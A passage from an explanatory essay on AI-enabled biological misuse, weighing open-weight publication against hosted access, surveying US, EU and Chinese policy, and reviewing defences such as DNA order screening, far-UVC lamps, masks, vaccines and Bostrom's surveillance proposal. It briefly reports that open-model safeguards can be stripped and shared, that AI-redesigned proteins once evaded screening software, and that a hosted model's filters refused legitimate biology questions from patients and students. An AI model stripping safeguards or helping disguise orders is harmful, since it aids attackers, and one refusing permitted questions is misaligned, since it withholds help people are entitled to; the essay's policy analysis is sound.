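Removable safeguards might still be worth having. In the baseline, Commey assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13 per cent. Under those assumptions, publishing a model with safeguards is much better than publishing it without them. But the share of misuse deterred may fall over time, because once one skilled person removes the safeguards and shares the altered copy, unskilled people only have to find it.

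Hosted safeguards also cost money. Amodei says Anthropic's biology filters account for close to 5 per cent of running costs, but that explains very little of a 45-fold difference in price. A developer that dropped its filters would still be far more expensive than DeepSeek.

The larger burden probably falls on people whom filters block by mistake, such as the patients and students whose biology questions Anthropic's model used to refuse, or the Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and other important organisations prepare for such refusals. They could keep a tested model on their own machines, not necessarily one the public can download. Or a developer could offer identified emergency workers a mode that refuses fewer requests and records everything they do. Neither arrangement would help a lone attacker much unless he stole somebody's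 credentials.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey scores each of the four policies by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-time loss for consequences that nobody can reverse, mainly because a laboratory can't recall published weights. With his baseline numbers, a head start for defenders followed by publication scores −1.067 in arbitrary units, immediate publication with safeguards −1.112, hosted access −1.459, and publication with almost no safeguards −1.955. The best head start came out at 1.72 years, but Commey had capped it at two, so he warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

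He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy scored best in each. He repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Best in, with the main ranges | Best in, with the wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Hosted access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

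The table's percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, as he says, so the 43.6 per cent for open weights with safeguards is not the chance that it is the right policy. Hosted access comes out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with the wide ones, even though only the ranges differ. Within the main ranges, its share rises from 2.5 per cent where opportunistic misuse is mildest to 38.2 per cent where it is most severe.

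The ranges also leave out the outcome that worries Amodei most. By a rough calculation from Commey's figures, with everything else at the baseline, hosted access does better than immediate publication with safeguards once the irreversible loss is 1.9 times his baseline, and better than the head start for defenders at about three times. His widest range stops at 2.4 times. Someone who thinks published weights carry even a small risk of a man-made pandemic might reasonably set the loss well above that, and hosted access would then win nearly every time, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible would set it near zero. Commey's framework can't settle this disagreement, because it takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input.

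His more useful result may be that publication is not justified merely because states find substitutes quickly. Defenders also have to turn access into protection at a competitive speed, and having more defenders has to make everybody safer.

### What governments do about open weights

The American government has so far been stricter with hosted models than with open ones. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans from using its two strongest models. Anthropic couldn't easily screen its users, so it withdrew both models from everyone for a time. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6, and that the restrictions made businesses more interested in open models, especially Chinese ones. Running an open model on its own computers protects a start-up from having the model withdrawn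 overnight.

In August the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme wouldn't cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei had asked for mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

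Citing the New York Times, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. It also reports that OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open weights while privately lobbying to restrict Chinese ones. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist for allegedly copying American models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In December, an American software trade group was asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

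An American ban on a Chinese model would illustrate Commey's worry about delaying the wrong people. A hospital in Ohio would obey the ban, but a criminal could still download the model's files from a server abroad.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the EU considers them capable enough to pose a systemic risk. Britain's AISI thinks open weights bring real benefits, but that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a permanent risk of misuse. It knows of no method that guarantees safety.

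China's policy may matter most, because the leading open models are Chinese and publishing them ends the delay for everyone else. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which companies would publish basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls would cover the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and some that rank among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. One of the Commerce Ministry's stated reasons is that "non-state actors" could use the technology to attack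 critical infrastructure, which is close to the fear that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

The draft may do little to slow publication, however. It would simplify procedures for exporting open-source AI, for example through automatic licences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that technology already public through an open-source release would be exempt. The law firm still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect as soon as the government announced it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that officials want to see what companies are exporting before deciding what to license. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account linked to state television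 said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to publish their models openly.

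## Can society protect itself by other means?

While developers withhold a dangerous model, the rest of society can prepare for its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the best models first show a dangerous ability and ends when anyone can get a model that has it.

Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that anyone can make the buffer last indefinitely, because a given ability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She accepts short delays and suggests using them for disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective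 equipment and faster vaccine production.

Toner admits that this might not be enough if AI advances very fast. Open models currently lag closed ones by three to eight months, which is too short a time to build a vaccine factory. But countries can start preparing for a pandemic before any particular model appears. Unlike a software patch, which fixes one flaw, a good mask filters out a virus regardless of which model helped to make it. In 2025, she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

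*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or how widely they have spread. It sorts measures by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For an engineered virus, checks on DNA orders would be avoidance, clean indoor air would be defence, and a vaccine developed after the outbreak would be remedy. One of the paper's historical examples is road safety in Britain, where speed limits and publicity campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. Society adapted to the car through deliberate effort, after a great many people had died.

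### Speeding up defence

Bostrom has long argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a version that also avoids giving more power to central authorities. He calls it decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He worries that where attacking is easy, people will turn to a strong protector who then stays in charge permanently. He adds that central authorities can make mistakes, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air.

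Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that beep when they detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak disappears within two months, before most people have done anything more drastic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect four others, and filters halve that to two. If 60 per cent of people then neither catch nor spread the virus, the number falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. With either measure alone, the number would stay above one and the outbreak would grow. The example shows why several mediocre defences together may work as well as one excellent one, but it isn't evidence that the testers will exist or that people will obey them.

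The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may be only a few years to build all this. He replies that the law could make people liable for the harm AI does, including the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. A laboratory that could be sued over a break-in has a reason to secure its machines, though a lawsuit won't deter a lone attacker who expects to die. If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a permit each week. This could delay the next model, but it wouldn't remove existing ones from home computers, which he deliberately exempts.

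### Thirty-six suppliers out of thirty-eight

Someone who can't get a sample of a virus might try to build it from its genetic code, and would usually need to buy DNA. Researchers showed that this was possible in 2002 by chemically synthesizing poliovirus. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups had developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily by the mid-2000s. A company compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA.

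The voluntary system worked badly in its best-known test. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing sequences from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The researchers had disguised the sequences with simple tricks. The pieces of DNA can't infect anyone by themselves, and a buyer would still have to do laboratory work that most beginners fail at. The failure still matters because ordering DNA is one of the few steps at which someone else can notice a lone attacker.

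Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

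The White House issued a compulsory DNA screening policy on 5 November, but it covers only people who take federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. New benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

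The rules therefore don't cover a lone attacker with no grant, who benefits unless his supplier chooses to screen everybody, as many suppliers with federally funded customers may do. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

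Biologists gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA qualified praise. According to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays a report from *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but worried about orders shorter than 50 units. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it doesn't cover machines already in use. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because there are new ways of assembling DNA. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on this problem, and they know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

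AI can also help people disguise an order. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the proteins would have been dangerous, and the screening companies fixed the flaw before the study came out. Screening is one part of biological defence that works like computer security, because a supplier can update its software overnight.

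Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screen and each of those catches a dangerous order 90 per cent of the time, an attacker has a 28 per cent chance of success with a randomly chosen supplier. His chance of succeeding at least once rises to 81 per cent if he can try five suppliers without consequences, but stays at 28 per cent if police stop him after the first refusal. Reporting may therefore matter more than refusing, and the new policy requires screeners to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

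### Ten days for every tenfold

If prevention fails, somebody has to notice the outbreak. British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022, although it had paralysed nobody there, and the health service offered children extra vaccine doses. But those scientists were looking for polio. To find a virus that nobody expects, laboratories have to read the genetic material of everything in a sample, and most of that material comes from harmless microbes.

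The benefit of a more sensitive test depends on how fast the virus spreads. In the earlier example, an attacker infected ten people and cases doubled every three days. A test that works when one person in 10,000 is infected, rather than one in 1,000, would give ten more days of warning. Another tenfold improvement would add only ten more, and a health ministry could easily spend that long debating whether the signal was real.

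Air disinfection works even when nobody knows an attack has happened. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength that damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) sprayed bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber whose air was replaced three times an hour. Five lamps, kept within American safety limits for skin, cut the amount of bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent, as much as replacing the air another 184 times an hour would have done. The chamber was empty, so the result may not carry over to a crowded classroom. The lamps also produce some ozone, so buildings still need ventilation. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to buy the lamps and install them in millions of rooms before an attack.

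Masks are cheap and familiar, yet the United States ran short of them in 2020. Its national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, which filter out at least 95 per cent of fine particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year, nearly 300 times as many. Reusable respirators would help, because a nurse can use one for months. A government could fairly easily store enough for the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies, and this may be the best value of any measure here.

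Designing the first Covid-19 vaccines took up very little of the eleven months before they received emergency approval. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic code in January 2020, and the first volunteer got a dose in March. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. One modelling study estimated that meeting this goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from Covid-19. But in August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

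Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would be too late for an unchecked epidemic that doubled every three days. Starting from ten cases, such an epidemic would in theory infect everyone on Earth in about 89 days. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to ten days, those ten cases would become only about 10,000 in 100 days. A fast vaccine is therefore much more useful to a country that has already slowed the virus by other means.

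### Must defence be slower?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports all these measures but expects only limited help from them. Because a virus spreads by itself, he thinks most of the damage would happen before whole populations could organise detection, vaccination and treatment. He thinks future technology might shift the balance towards defence, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

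Esvelt, the MIT biologist, is more hopeful. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argues that protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal light could keep a society running through even a severe pandemic. Amodei is right about defences that begin only once an attack is under way, but his argument is weaker against lamps and masks that are already in place, because nobody has to produce them while the virus spreads. Someone must have paid for them in advance, though, and they don't protect against diseases that spread by insects, water or sex. Esvelt also warns of a virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill, in which case people wouldn't know to put on their masks.

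The cost of protection is modest compared with some of the risks. In 2021 the American government proposed a pandemic preparedness plan costing about $65 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. Congress never fully funded it. In the invented example, the extra risk from AI was equivalent to Americans losing about $370 billion a year if an attack would kill 100 million people. The plan would then be worthwhile if it removed two or three per cent of that risk. If an attack would kill only a million people, the extra risk would be equivalent to about $4 billion a year, which is less than the plan would cost. Natural pandemics would probably justify the plan anyway, since Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans.

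Biological defence can probably catch up with many airborne threats, but there is little sign that it has. Most of the methods are available or nearly available, and the usual obstacle is that governments lose interest between pandemics.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom doubts that specific defences can protect civilisation against every dangerous invention. There might be no affordable defence against some inventions, and for those he considers two general remedies: police who can stop almost anyone before they act, and a global authority that can make states cooperate.

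Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI screens the recordings, and if it flags something suspicious, an officer can speak to the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost about $1.2 trillion, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

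The system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of punishment. At one in a million, that is about 8,300 people worldwide. If the system missed one in a thousand of them, about eight would get through. If one innocent person in 10,000 were wrongly accused, that would be about 830,000 people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would accept imprisoning innocent people at that ratio after losing a few great cities. He may be right, but the public's willingness to accept this would be a reason to fear the system as well as the attackers.

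The main objection is that the remedy risks tyranny. A dictator with the Panopticon could identify opponents before they organised, and if a world government went bad, people would have no other country to escape to or compare with their own. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a system would probably do more harm than good, since states can be as dangerous as the people they watch. Vaccines and protective equipment could reduce the risk from a biological attack without such a system.

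Bostrom discusses most of these dangers. He says that protection against dangerous inventions is one reason for surveillance and global governance, and a stronger one the more likely such inventions are, but he doesn't judge the overall balance. He argues against waiting, because if somebody published an easy method of mass destruction, governments might have only days to respond, far too little time to build a surveillance system. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, while admitting that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". Several independent bodies might have to give permission before anyone could use it, much like the permits for Buterin's chips.

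This reply is fair, and critics are wrong to say that he simply recommends the Panopticon. But he ends by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection, so it isn't surprising that many people read the paper as advocacy. His case is strongest for an invention that no other defence can stop. For an airborne virus, governments should at least try the lamps and masks before making everyone wear a camera.

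Global governance matters because an attacker in one country that refused to police its citizens could threaten everyone. Nuclear arms control is a partial precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* says that controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Downloaded models have no such bottleneck, though powerful chips and synthetic DNA may offer weaker ones. Rival governments do share an interest in stopping terrorists, and in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts explore whether their countries could coordinate against them.

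### Which attackers each measure stops

| Measure | Lone attacker | Organised group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes, if suppliers screen everyone | Partly | Hardly, since it can make its own DNA |
| Informants | Rarely, since he may tell nobody | Yes | Sometimes |
| Threat of retaliation | No, if he expects to die | Sometimes | Yes, if others can prove who attacked |
| Treaties and inspections | Only if states then police him | Only if states then police it | Partly |
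| Near-total surveillance | Mostly | Mostly | No, since the state runs it |
| Detection, clean air, masks and vaccines | Yes, for diseases they cover | Yes, for diseases they cover | Partly, since it can design around them |

Retaliation also depends on knowing whom to blame, so a state that expects to stay hidden might be as hard to deter as someone who expects to die. American investigators took nearly seven years to settle on Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a warning that AI could help design agents that existing methods can't trace.

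The measures in the last row don't require anyone to identify the attacker or even know there is one. They would work equally well against a laboratory accident or a virus from a bat. The lamps might also prevent some flu in an ordinary winter.
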